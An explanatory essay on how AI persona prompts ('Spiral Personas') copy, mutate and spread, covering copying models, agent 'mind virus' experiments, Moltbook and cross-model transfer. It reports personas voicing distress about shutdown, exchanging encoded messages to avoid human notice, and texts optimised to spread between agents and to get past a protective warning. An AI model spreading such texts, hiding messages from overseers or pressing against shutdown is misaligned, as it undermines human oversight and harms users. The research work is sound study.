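To see how much of this pattern would appear anyway, Adamic and colleagues used the Yule process, a model of copying in which no wording has an advantage. It starts with a single copy. Every existing copy is equally likely to be the source of the next one, and every new copy has the same chance of containing a change, which starts a new variant. After a long time, the probability that a variant has at least y copies is:

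```
r = mutation rate / (1 - mutation rate)

P(at least y copies) = (1 + r) x Γ(1 + r) x Γ(y) / Γ(y + 1 + r)
```

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The published formula begins with r instead of 1 + r, which must be a misprint, because every variant has at least one copy and so the probability for y = 1 has to be 1. The chance of at least two copies is 1/(2 + r). Multiplying that by 2/(3 + r) gives the chance of at least three, multiplying again by 3/(4 + r) gives the chance of at least four, and so on.

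For the health care text, r is 0.11/0.89, or about 0.124. The model then predicts:

| Copies | Share of variants with at least that many |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 47% |
| 10 | 7.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.045% |

More than half the variants never get a second copy, and about one in 2,200 gets at least a thousand. This happens because a variant with 100 copies gives people 100 chances to copy it, so it tends to stay ahead.

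The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unevenly copies are spread across variants. It is 0 if every variant has the same number of copies and close to 1 if a single variant has nearly all of them. For low mutation rates, the model predicts a value of about (1 − mutation rate)/(1 + mutation rate), which here is 0.89/1.11, or 0.80. Adding up the exact probabilities gives about 0.84. Either way, the outcome is very unequal even though every wording is equally good.

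The Facebook data look much like this. In nearly all the largest texts, variants with ten times as many copies were about a hundred times rarer, as the model predicts when mutation rates are low. Across 876 texts for which nearly every post followed a friend's, the mutation rate and the Gini coefficient correlated at −0.97. The correlation weakened to −0.60 for texts whose posts more often had no visible source, probably because the researchers could not measure the mutation rate well. Mutation rates would be even harder to measure for prompts collected from a few public forums.

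The correlation is less decisive than it sounds, though. If only the original wording could spread and nobody ever copied a changed version, the Gini coefficient would be one minus the mutation rate, which also falls as mutation rises. Most of the Facebook texts fell between this extreme and the Yule prediction, so some wordings may have had an advantage. Stronger evidence for luck is that texts didn't settle on a best wording. Their mutation rates stayed about the same over time, and people were as likely to change a popular variant as an unpopular one. Most edits probably didn't affect a text's chances of spreading, though a few probably did.

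The model failed for a handful of texts that were games. One asked people to add their place of birth. Nearly everyone changed the text as instructed, but many people come from the same large cities, so they arrived at the same wording independently. The same thing could happen with a persona prompt that has a blank for the character's name. If a hundred people each choose "Nova", that variant will look popular even though nobody copied it.

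### Why the most common wording may not be the best

Suppose two wordings of Marta's prompt start with one copy each, and people make 98 more, each an exact copy of a randomly chosen existing one. Every division of the 100 copies, from 1 and 99 to 99 and 1, is then equally likely. One wording will end up at least three times as common as the other about half the time, and at least nine times as common about one time in five. Someone who saw only the final counts might attribute the difference to the wording, even though it arose by chance.

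A head start matters even more. Suppose a prompt reaches 200 copies with a mutation rate of 0.11 and no wording has an advantage. The average number of copies for each variant depends on when it arose:

| The variant first appears as | Average copies at the end |
| --- | --- |
| the 1st copy | 117 |
| the 10th copy | 14 |
| the 50th copy | 3.4 |
| the 150th copy | 1.3 |

The original has more than half the copies just by being first. The same head start could inflate the ratio for "paste if you agree", because if a text's original wording included the phrase, the oldest variant is counted among those that have it. The averages are also sensitive to a few enormous variants, and the phrases with the highest ratios rank there partly by luck. "Paste if you agree" very likely does help, since its ratio draws on 25 different texts, but the true advantage is probably smaller than 2.84.

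### A test for persona prompts

A researcher who suspects that one variant of a prompt has an advantage should start with a collection that still has its duplicates and dates. The researcher should estimate the mutation rate from the family tree, simulate the Yule process many times with each variant starting when it really did, and then remove as many copies from each simulation as he or she thinks are missing from the collection. If the real variant has more copies than in nearly all the simulations, luck is a poor explanation.

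A researcher who picks the most successful variant first and tests it afterwards will often find a false advantage. In the example with 200 copies, a wording that first appears as the 50th copy has less than a 1% chance of reaching 15 copies. But the collection will contain about 22 changed wordings, and if each has a 1% chance of doing surprisingly well for its age, the chance that at least one does is about 20%.

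A variant that passes this test may have spread because somebody with a large following posted it, rather than because of its wording. The evidence would be stronger if the same change helped in several places where people introduced it separately. Suppose people independently added a bread emoji to Marta's prompt eight times, and we compare each new version with a sibling that appeared on the same platform in the same week. If the emoji makes no difference, the version with it should win about half the time, and the chance that it wins at least seven of the eight comparisons is 3.5%.

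An even better approach would be to randomly assign harmless variants to similar groups of volunteers and count how many people passed each one on. Laboratory studies have done something similar with texts written and selected by models, but they can't show what people choose to copy.

Persona prompts also break some of the model's assumptions, such as that each copy reflects a separate person's decision. In the health care text, 4.4% of posts were repeats by the same person, but some accounts in Lopez's survey posted almost nothing except their persona's writing, so it would be better to count accounts than posts. Automatic copying is a bigger problem, because when thousands of agents fetch an instruction file from one server, one person's decision produces thousands of copies of the new wording. A simulation that counted each copy as a choice would make the wording appear to have an enormous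 advantage.

A Facebook text spreads if people like it, but a seed prompt must also produce a persona that the person who pastes it wants to keep. A variant could spread because it looks mysterious, even if it has no effect on the model, and a very effective one could fail because it looks dull. Copy counts can't separate a prompt's appeal to people from its effect on the model, so the researcher would also need transcripts of what each variant produced.

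### Persona prompts as parasites

If some variants do have an advantage, it should be possible to predict what kind. *Persona Parasitology*, published in February 2026, tries to do this. It treats the persona as only a symptom of the pattern being copied, so a sincere and kind persona can belong to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. Personas that express distress about being shut down might be common because expressing distress gets people to act, whether or not anything is suffering.

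Parasites that need their host alive and active tend to do less harm than those that don't. The essay applies this to the four routes by which personas spread:

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long relationship with one user | To keep coming back for months | Low |
| Public posting | To function long enough to post | Higher |
| Training data | To upload the text once | Potentially highest |
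| Exchange between AIs | Nothing | Selection no longer limits it |

The essay makes four predictions from this. Distinct strains should appear within about a year, each suited to a route, a platform or a type of user. Behaviours that help the pattern spread, such as seeking continuity, forming a pair with a user and passing on seeds, should outlast decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols. If companies or websites suppress these personas, harder-to-detect versions should appear within months. Cases should divide into quiet, nearly harmless ones and dramatic, harmful ones, with fewer in between.

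It also states what would count against it. If the personas still had much the same behaviour, style and audience in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. If individual personas used several routes at once, the comparison with parasites would be less useful. The second point is already a difficulty for the essay, because in the typical case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* one persona used several routes. The strains would have had to separate from that starting point.

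The essay lists several ways prompts differ from parasites. Besides mixing freely, they live in models that companies replace every few months, which could favour very adaptable patterns or just drive many extinct. Models can also reason about what works, so a pattern could improve by design rather than by lucky mutation. And people control training and the platforms, so they can change the environment on purpose.

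One commenter on the essay goes further and argues that natural selection doesn't apply at all, because training shapes a model's behaviour directly and companies copy the finished model without errors, leaving no variation for selection to act on. This is a good objection to treating the models themselves as evolving. It is weaker against the texts, which people do change when they copy them, as they did on Facebook. It is still unclear whether changes to a text affect how often people copy it, but the Facebook study suggests that most don't.

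Deliberate design is the more serious problem for the essay. If a user notices that a prompt has stopped working and rewrites it, the new version fits its environment better, but competition between variants did not produce it. The essay accepts that design and selection are worth distinguishing. A family tree could help, because selection should leave many failed variants beside each successful one, while a deliberate repair may need only one or two attempts. But failed variants are the copies most likely to be missing.

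### When the environment changes

Whether a wording has an advantage depends on which model people use it with. For most Spiral Personas, that model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI changed repeatedly and then withdrew.

Even the name "GPT-4o" covered several different models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during its first year, all meant to change its personality and helpfulness. One of them, which flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, reached everyone by 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began to remove it three days later. Anyone who posted a prompt that weekend with the note "works on GPT-4o" was describing a version that was gone by the middle of the week.

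In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days the company said it would keep GPT-4o available to paying users (Fortune, 2026). In early September, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was now testing this and that the system switched models one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). The announcement had used acute distress as its example, but The Decoder reported that Turley's description extended to emotional topics generally.

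On 3 October, OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. OpenAI presented these changes as help for people in distress, not as action against personas. They could still have interrupted many personas, since a conversation about whether a companion will survive the next update is likely to be emotional.

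On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business and education customers could use it in custom chatbots until 3 April, and that existing conversations would continue on newer models. A single chat can therefore contain replies from two models, with nothing in the user's prompt to show where the model changed.

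Developers could still use three versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, gave 23 October 2026 as the closing date for the earliest. OpenAI will shut down the other two, from August and November 2024, on 14 January 2027. Those two came out months before the surge in Spiral Personas, so they may never have behaved like the version in which most of the personas appeared. 量子位 also describes users still campaigning for GPT-4o in October, one of whom proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model. People evidently still want the model, but this doesn't show that they still copy seeds.

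These dates matter for any test of advantage. If one variant of a prompt works only on GPT-4o and another works on most models, the first might be spreading faster in January 2026 but work almost nowhere by March. Totals for the whole year would make it look like the worse variant all along. It makes more sense to compare variants within periods when the available models stayed the same, then check whether their order changed after each date. Blocking a prompt can have the same effect as withdrawing a model. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng et al., 2023) found that later versions of DAN generally worked more often than earlier ones, and attributed this to OpenAI having blocked the older versions.

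The gaps between the dates could also help identify the cause of a decline. If prompts written for GPT-4o declined in ordinary chats after 13 February but stayed in use in business customers' custom chatbots until April, the withdrawal would be the likely cause. But few people probably kept a Spiral Persona in a chatbot at work, and outsiders can't easily see those chatbots' instructions.

### How the predictions have fared

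The essay's deadline of late 2026 has arrived, and nobody seems to have repeated Lopez's survey in a way that would settle the matter. The scattered observations mostly suggest decline. Someone who had been tracking cases rechecked them in December 2025 and found only about half still active. A moderator of a Reddit community that used to get many such posts had the impression that they had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Neither figure measures how often people copy prompts, and the second isn't a count. The December check came before GPT-4o was withdrawn from ChatGPT, so the decline seems to have already begun by then, perhaps because of the rerouting or because people lost interest.

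One reader of *Persona Parasitology* argues that few new cases appeared after GPT-4o was retired, and concludes that the behaviour came from how OpenAI had trained that model, with the seeds and spores contributing little. The timing fits, and if the texts alone were enough, we would expect the personas to have continued elsewhere in similar numbers. The argument would be stronger with counts from before and after February. Other companies may also have trained their models against such personas, in which case the texts could have mattered on GPT-4o and still failed elsewhere.

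There is no good evidence that distinct strains have formed. This counts somewhat against the essay, but less than it would have if the personas had kept spreading. The essay warned that strains might take longer to show if the affected population stayed small. If a prompt takes two weeks to pass from one person to the next, the ten months since February allow only about twenty generations. The model most of the personas depended on was also gone for much of that time.

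The prediction that behaviours outlast decoration is the easiest to test with old texts. A researcher would need to count how often each feature survives when a prompt is copied. Small differences compound quickly. If people keep a symbol 90% of the time and an instruction to seek continuity 98% of the time, then after twenty rounds of copying 12% of lineages will still have the symbol and 67% will still have the instruction. The count has to use the prompts, not the personas' replies, because a model might talk about continuity whatever the prompt contains. The behaviour would then seem to survive copying when the model was producing it afresh each time.

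Decoration could also last longer than the essay predicts. The essay notes that Christianity has kept some of its imagery for thousands of years, and that spirals may have a function if models associate them with recursion and growth. Symbols might also help sympathetic users find each other. If so, they would survive on friendly forums and disappear where moderators search for them, so the results of a study that covered only one kind of forum could depend on which kind it was.

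On the prediction about evasion, Lopez's survey had already found personas exchanging encoded messages and discussing how to avoid human notice before OpenAI introduced rerouting, so that behavior can't be a response to rerouting. Evidence of a response would be a family whose wording changed soon after a particular restriction, with the new variants spreading only where the restriction applied. But a search will miss the best-hidden variants, so finding none is weak evidence that none exist.

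The prediction about harm has a similar problem. People who have a quiet, pleasant relationship with a persona seldom post about it, and journalists report the worst cases. Public cases will therefore tend to be dramatic, even if most cases are moderate. To test the prediction, researchers would have to choose users without knowing their outcomes, then follow them over time.

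## What changes when a language model passes the prompt on

People who paste a text usually copy it exactly, as about nine in ten did with the health care text on Facebook. A language model can also copy a text exactly, for example by running a command that duplicates a file. But when it rewords a message, it may change every sentence at once, without anybody deciding to edit the text.

Researchers study this with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant receives a text from the one before and passes it on, as in the children's game of telephone. Small losses compound in such a chain. If lost details never return, one that each model keeps 90% of the time has a 35% chance of surviving ten steps (0.9 to the tenth power):

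| Chance of keeping a detail at each step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

### How much survives a chain of retellings

About 90% of the correct content in a short note can realistically survive each handover from one agent to the next. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested six models on small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents each played one life and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. For the two strongest models, 87 to 89% of the rules that were right in one note were still right in the next.

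The notes never lost all their correct rules, because the next player could rediscover missing ones by playing the game. With one of these models, 14% of the missing rules turned up in the following note. If 11% of the correct rules drop out at each step and 14% of the missing ones appear, the share of correct rules should settle at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%, which is close to the 50% that Liu observed. Someone who receives a persona prompt has no game from which to recover missing details. If a retelling of the lighthouse prompt leaves out the goat's name, Biscuit, later copyists can't recover it unless they find another copy.

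Liu also compared the chains with a single agent that played all eight lives and remembered everything, and the chains did worse. When the writer of each note could also read the full record of earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, in the ten games where each had lost the most. Most of the loss therefore came from summarising summaries rather than from the notes being short. We should expect the same with prompts. Ten agents that each retell the original will probably stay closer to it than ten that each retell the previous agent's version, so a link to the original could prevent a lot of drift.

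The loss also varies from step to step. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story about library renovations through chains of 100 calls to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, telling the model each time to share the important parts with the next agent. Of 26 details, about nine survived on average, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Falling from 26 details to nine in 20 steps means losing about 5% per step. At that rate, the average chain would have kept only about a tenth of one detail after 100 steps.

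We would expect this if some details are much easier to lose than others. The name of the city survived in every chain, while quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared within a few steps. A single retention rate such as 90% is therefore too low for some parts of a prompt and far too high for others.

Studies of other tasks have also found that the text changes most in the early steps. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models repeatedly paraphrased their own output, and on one dataset most of the change in how certain the text sounded came in the first paraphrase. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit documents and then undo the edits, ten times in a row. The best model kept 96.8% of the content after one round and 80.9% after ten. If it had lost 3.2% of the remaining content in every round, only 72%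 would have been left.

These edits were much harder than copying, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Even so, Laban and colleagues found that mistakes were sparse but severe. Such mistakes are more useful than general rewording for building a family tree of prompts, because a dropped line can link two copies that both lack it.

Retelling tends to destroy such evidence. Here is a shortened lighthouse prompt, followed by an invented retelling:

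```
You are Osric Penhale, keeper of the lighthouse on Gannet Rock.
Your only company is a goat called Biscuit.
Mention her once in every reply. Speak plainly and never say goodbye.
```

Act as a lighthouse keeper on Gannet Rock who lives with a goat.
Speak plainly and mention the goat in your replies.
```

The retelling keeps the place and the general idea, but nearly every retelling would keep these, so they can't show which copies are closely related. It loses the exact names, the word "once" and the rule about goodbyes, which would have been the best evidence of that.

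### What the retold texts converge on

Retelling can also make different texts more alike. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and after 100 steps they all averaged close to 4.4. An ecstatic post about a new job fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity. A text that presented three points of view kept fewer than one of them on average, and it typically gained an unrequested numbered list.

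A persona prompt depends heavily on its voice, so this kind of retelling could ruin the prompt even if it kept the facts about the character. A breathless seed prompt would probably become calmer and more orderly. But the instruction was to share the important parts, and a model told to preserve the style might do much better.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), an early study of such chains, found that where a text ended up depended on the starting text, the instructions, and the model and its size. The pull towards a typical level was stronger for toxicity than for length. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) used chains of translations and found that adding languages or models often increased the distortion. A seed that travels through Spanish and Thai forums may therefore change faster than one that stays in English.

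In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase sentences repeatedly. Some sentences settled into a small set of recurring wordings, while others kept changing throughout the experiment. The outcome depended partly on the starting sentence and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Once a prompt has settled into such a loop, a reader can't tell from its wording whether it has been rephrased ten times or a hundred.

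Convergence is a serious problem for textual criticism because it makes the same change more likely to arise independently. Thousands of people may use the same model, which is a bit like one scribe copying every manuscript in Europe. If two retellings of the lighthouse prompt both lack the name "Biscuit", they may both descend from a version without it, or the model may tend to drop pets' names.

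Unlike a medieval scribe, a model is often still available for testing. A researcher could ask it to retell the suspected parent 100 times and count how often each change appears. If the goat's name disappears in 40 of the retellings, its absence from two copies is little evidence that they are related. If "plainly" never becomes "slowly", two copies that share that change are much more likely to be related. The test requires the right model and a reasonable guess at the instruction it received, so it will be less useful for old posts.

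This research still has large gaps. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) points out that the earlier chain studies it reviews never varied the format of the message, so they can't show whether a list of rules survives better than a paragraph. Most chain experiments also tell the model to summarise, paraphrase or translate, so they show what happens when a model retells a text, but not how often it would choose to retell one it could have copied exactly.

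### Texts that ask to be copied

Papadopoulos and colleagues gave their agents this choice. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. Some of their examples were harmless, such as concern for whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate humans.

In one experiment, the first agent had the text in its persona file, a SOUL.md like the one OpenClaw uses. It met a new agent, and each had ten turns to act or send messages. The researchers then erased the conversation, so the new agent kept only what it had saved in its files. Next, they introduced that agent to another new one. They ran several such meetings at each step and continued the chain only from agents that had adopted the text.

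Messages often kept spreading after their content had changed. One began as a case for AI rights, but later agents dropped that argument and passed on only a tradition of treating each other as real. Another began by promoting American dominance and ended up as a remark about the computer systems the agents ran on. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this drift to agents merging the text with their existing persona files and retelling the message in their own words, often making it more acceptable to the next agent. Somebody who counted only how many agents passed something on would have missed this change, because the rate of spread didn't fall as the original message faded.

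The researchers then had a model revise the texts over many rounds and kept the ones that performed best. Many of the successful texts included a request for agents to copy them word for word. For texts with a request for a specific action, the rate of spread dropped slightly at the second step and then stayed fairly constant. The request for exact copying works like "copy and paste" in a Facebook chain message, except that it can make a model accurately copy text it would otherwise have paraphrased.

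The scoring rewarded texts both for spreading and for keeping their original belief or action, so a text that spread equally well but changed its message would have scored lower. Outside the laboratory, there may be no reward for keeping the message the same, so this result doesn't prove that exact copying will prevail wherever agents exchange texts.

A longer experiment gives some idea of what happens when the researchers don't constantly revise the texts. They ran four of the action texts through 20 steps, keeping only each agent's persona file between meetings. All four were still spreading at the end. The researchers measured change by the share of each copy's six-word sequences that came from the original, much as Broder and colleagues compared web pages. For two of the texts, altered versions appeared but died out, and most of the final copies were identical to the original. The other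 two accumulated changes, and one of them split into a group with almost none of the original wording and another that stayed closer to it.

Some altered copies had gained a growing list of the agents that passed them on. Such a list, like the lists of names on the e-mail petitions, would be a great help in tracing a text. One altered text had also gained a passage that allowed later agents to change it, so not every successful version required exact copying.

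The researchers tested the final versions in 50 new meetings each, and some versions of two texts spread better than the originals. They conclude that selection can make such texts more contagious. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A version with a true success rate of 50% could easily score from 36% to 64% in 50 meetings, and the best of several versions will tend to look better than it is.

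### Where the text is stored and which model reads it

A text's chance of being passed on depended heavily on where the agent had saved it:

| Where the agent saved the text | Share of agents that adopted it | Next agent adopted it | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

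The program loads the persona file in every session, whereas the agent has to open other files itself. Agents that had saved the text elsewhere often missed it or ignored its instructions. Without the failures caused by the sender, the success rates are much closer, at 71% and 55%. Most of the difference therefore came from whether the agent tried to pass the text on, not from how persuasive it was.

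At a success rate of 55%, an agent has to meet about two others, on average, to pass the text to one of them, compared with about six at a rate of 17%. The copies most likely to produce further copies are therefore in persona files, which outsiders can rarely collect.

Spread also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never spread the texts. Even when one was already in its own persona file, it removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its persona file was empty. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, so more capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Content mattered as well. In a separate experiment with teams of coding agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both resisted the text about AI dominance, while harmless texts spread more widely.

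A short warning was the most effective protection. The researchers added a paragraph to the persona file that described self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to pass them on, and this stopped the action texts completely. They then developed texts meant to overcome the warning and tested more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5, but none got past the first new agent. The warning probably worked because a text had to include an open request to be passed on in order to spread well, and the warning described this request. It might not work as well against a persona that agents passed on without such a request.

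Some warned agents persuaded the sender to delete the text. One sender replaced it with a note about what it had been carrying. An investigator could learn from such a note that a copy had existed, but not its exact wording.

These rates can't be treated as estimates for real agents. The agents in the chain usually started with no work to do, had a partner waiting, and could edit their own persona files. Agents with coding tasks often worked on those instead and didn't pass the text on. Most of the experiments used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers chose partly because they were susceptible, and the texts had been developed for those two models. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may be more resistant, but the result for GPT-5.4 is a good reason not to assume so.

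### Where the recurring themes come from

Many of the texts had themes that had little to do with their message, such as resonance, mirrors and the survival of consciousness. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed the resemblance to Lopez's Spiral Personas. The themes might have been common because they helped the texts spread, or because the model that wrote them tended to produce such themes.

To find out, the researchers had the same model, Kimi K2.5, write new texts that went through no selection. They used both their original request and a more neutral one that avoided some of the language about memory loss and persona files. Another model then checked each text for six themes:

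| Theme | Neutral request, no selection | Original request, no selection | Texts that did well in selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resonance, echoes and mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| An inevitable convergence | 45% | 50% | 14% |

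Selection made little difference to most of the themes, and convergence became much rarer. The writing model evidently supplied most of the themes. The neutrally worded request nearly halved the share of texts about consciousness and persistence. Four of the five other models tested used many of the same themes, but the fifth, Llama 3.3, rarely did.

The table is weaker evidence on whether the themes help a text spread, because a theme that 96% of the texts already have before selection can hardly become more common. The researchers therefore removed the themes and tested the texts again. Among the coding agents, texts without the themes spread less well, particularly the harmful texts. But rewritten texts that kept some of the themes also did worse than the originals, though usually by less. Part of the drop therefore came from rewriting a text that had been carefully tuned.

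The results in the chain of agents were also mixed. Removing the themes usually made the texts about beliefs less effective, with one clear exception. It made little overall difference to the texts about actions, although one did much worse on one model and another did much better. The researchers also developed some successful texts that left out most of the themes from the start. The themes probably help some texts a little, but a text can spread well without them.

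For tracing, the origin of the themes matters more than their effect. Two people who separately ask a model for a seed about AI consciousness may both receive one that mentions resonance and mirrors, so those words are poor evidence that one seed came from the other.

### What happened on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook copied messages without anyone setting up a chain for them. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, collected nearly 129,000 posts and comments from the site's first three and a half days, and 34.1% were exact duplicates. Holtz reports that seven messages, including cryptocurrency advertisements, made up 16.1% of the total, but the counts listed in the paper add up to only about 7.5%.

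Holtz concludes that agents copied these templates word for word without adapting them, mainly because only 0.2% of random pairs of distinct messages had a similarity above 0.5, based on shared words. But random pairs are a poor way to look for variants. If about 85,000 messages were distinct, a family of 1,000 reworded copies would account for only about one pair in 7,000. Holtz found one pair in 500 above the threshold, so the result doesn't rule out such a family. Two of the seven most common messages were in fact versions of the same advertisement. Exact copying was clearly widespread, but adapted copies could have been common too.

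Exact duplicates can appear without a model choosing to copy anything. A simple program can post the same advertisement a thousand times, and a model can give the same stock reply to many posts. Holtz couldn't tell whether some of the most repetitive text came from coordinated spam or from models stuck in a loop.

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked directly for texts passing from agent to agent. They started with 1.4 million Moltbook posts published up to 18 March 2026 and removed a large spam campaign, which left about 700,000. They then used a keyword search and a model to narrow these to about 2,000 posts that seemed designed to spread themselves, from roughly 400 accounts. Finally, they searched for related posts by looking for shared links and names, matching ten-word sequences, and similar meanings.

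The study found several attempts to spread prompts between agents, but no sustained spread. In nearly every group, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts. One message asked agents to post in a particular community and include the same invitation in their own posts. Some did, but when the seven most regular accounts stopped posting, the others soon stopped too. A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to sustained spread. Other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down, but fewer than ten posts with its installation instructions came from anyone else. Some of that activity may also have come from people who had heard about the religion elsewhere.

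The search's keywords favoured texts that openly asked agents to repost them or change their files, so it could have missed a persona that agents imitated without being asked. The researchers also couldn't see whether an agent had saved a text in its persona file without posting it. The finding is good evidence against a large, obvious chain of reposts in the site's first two months, but not against all copying between agents.

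To study the problem safely, the researchers also built a private imitation of Moltbook. They tried many texts, including a harmless "welcome" tradition with instructions for each newcomer to save a small file and write a similar welcome for the next. Some posts persuaded the first agent that read them, but none that relied on persuasion alone spread to a second agent. One agent that adopted the welcome tradition wrote a long reflection on its arrival and mentioned the instructions only in passing.

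Other posts on the site probably encouraged this drift. Six agents had filled it with discussions of consciousness and digital souls before the experiment began, so the newcomer had philosophical writing to imitate. Moltbook itself is larger and more varied, so its agents might have changed the welcome differently.

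## How the same persona appears in a different model

Most Spiral Personas began in GPT-4o, but people soon reported similar ones in Gemini, Grok and Claude. Cross-model transfer means that a persona first seen in one model appears in another. Models trained on much the same text may produce similar characters independently, so the term doesn't imply that anything passed between the models.

A shared individual persona is better evidence of a link between two models than a shared type of persona. Two models could easily come up with a lonely lighthouse keeper independently. If both produce Osric Penhale, a keeper who lives on Gannet Rock with a goat called Biscuit, some text has almost certainly connected them. Textual critics similarly treat a shared typo in an odd name as better evidence of a link between texts than a shared idea.

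### Four explanations and what each predicts

Fine-tuning, which appears in the last row below, means giving a finished model further training on a smaller set of examples.

| Explanation | Where the persona should appear | What should match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt carries the persona | In any capable model that receives the text | Arbitrary details from the prompt, such as the goat's name |
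| The prompt triggers a disposition that both models already have | In models with that disposition, sometimes after a quite different prompt or none | The type and the style, with different details |
| Texts about the persona entered the training data | Only in models trained after the texts became public, perhaps after no more than a name | Details from widely posted texts |
| Someone fine-tuned the second model on the first one's output | Only in the fine-tuned version, even without a prompt | Whatever the training examples had in common |

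These explanations can all be partly right. A long spore may supply a persona's name and history while the model supplies the mystical tone. A short seed can't describe much, so most of what follows it has to come from the model or the user.

### Trying the same prompt on other models

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports that Lopez tried "a few" seeds on ChatGPT 5 and got a persona with the right feel about half the time. People in these communities had complained that ChatGPT 5 was less prone to such personas than GPT-4o, so the result is some evidence that seeds can work on a model they weren't written for. But both models come from OpenAI, Lopez alone judged the replies, and the test included no chats without a seed for comparison. The sample was also tiny. If Lopez tried six seeds and three worked, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

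Later trials of a single seed gave mixed results. On ChatGPT 5, with memory and custom settings turned off, the reply felt much like the original persona, though the model was more careful to present it as a story. Somebody else sent the seed to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, and the model mostly ignored it. It sometimes pointed out that it couldn't literally speak, and otherwise just offered to help. Another version, ChatGPT-4o-latest, first answered like a therapist, but the conversation became very strange after the tester raised the temperature.

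The two versions of GPT-4o differed more than we would expect if the prompt alone produced the persona. The plain API version was probably released in 2024, before the surge in Spiral Personas. But only one person tested this, in a few attempts, which isn't enough to separate the effect of the version from that of the temperature.

In the widest trial, a user who commented on Lopez's survey had a persona condense itself into a short text, then pasted the text into new chats on several models. The user reports that the same persona came back in GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Kimi and an earlier version of Claude. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, soon drifted back to their usual manner. The user was deeply absorbed in the persona at the time and the only judge of whether it was the same one.

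People disagree about how well personas survive a move to a different model. Lopez found that most large models could keep a Spiral Persona going, and that the persona itself often suggested the move. According to 2026 research on persona replication, pasting a conversation into a different model generally doesn't reproduce the persona accurately. Both could be right if most models can produce a Spiral Persona but few can reproduce a particular one. That difference matters to a user who wants a companion back, but a survey of Reddit posts will mostly miss it.

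Another reader of Lopez's survey ran something close to a control. The reader gave two models, Qwen3 and o3, text from a program that generates new-age nonsense, and both replied with even more mystical text. The reader then scrambled passages from two esoteric books so that each word plausibly followed the one before but the whole made no sense. None of the models given this scrambled text responded with a mystical persona. However, when the reader pasted one model's analysis of it into a new chat, the analysis set off the mystical style.

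The reader concluded that a prompt needs some minimum of coherence, which fits the results and counts against the idea that a few mystical words are enough. The results also suggest that a prompt doesn't have to describe a persona, since the nonsense generator had nothing to do with AI. But a model that answers mystical text with mystical text may only be matching its style, and the reader didn't check whether a lasting character appeared.

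Lopez also tested how much very compressed text can convey. Some personas write messages almost entirely in emoji and other symbols, apparently as miniature spores. Lopez gave one of these messages to several models, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 gave loosely similar readings about freeing the mind from restrictions. Kimi K2 read it as advice on protecting human imagination while machines help people think, and Claude Sonnet 4 said it saw no meaning in it. Lopez concluded that such messages convey some meaning, but inaccurately, and mostly because the emoji depict the ideas.

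On the whole, these trials fit the comparison of seeds to prions, in which the seed is only a trigger. They don't establish it, because almost nobody recorded whether arbitrary details from the prompt appeared in the output.

### What models have in common without any contact

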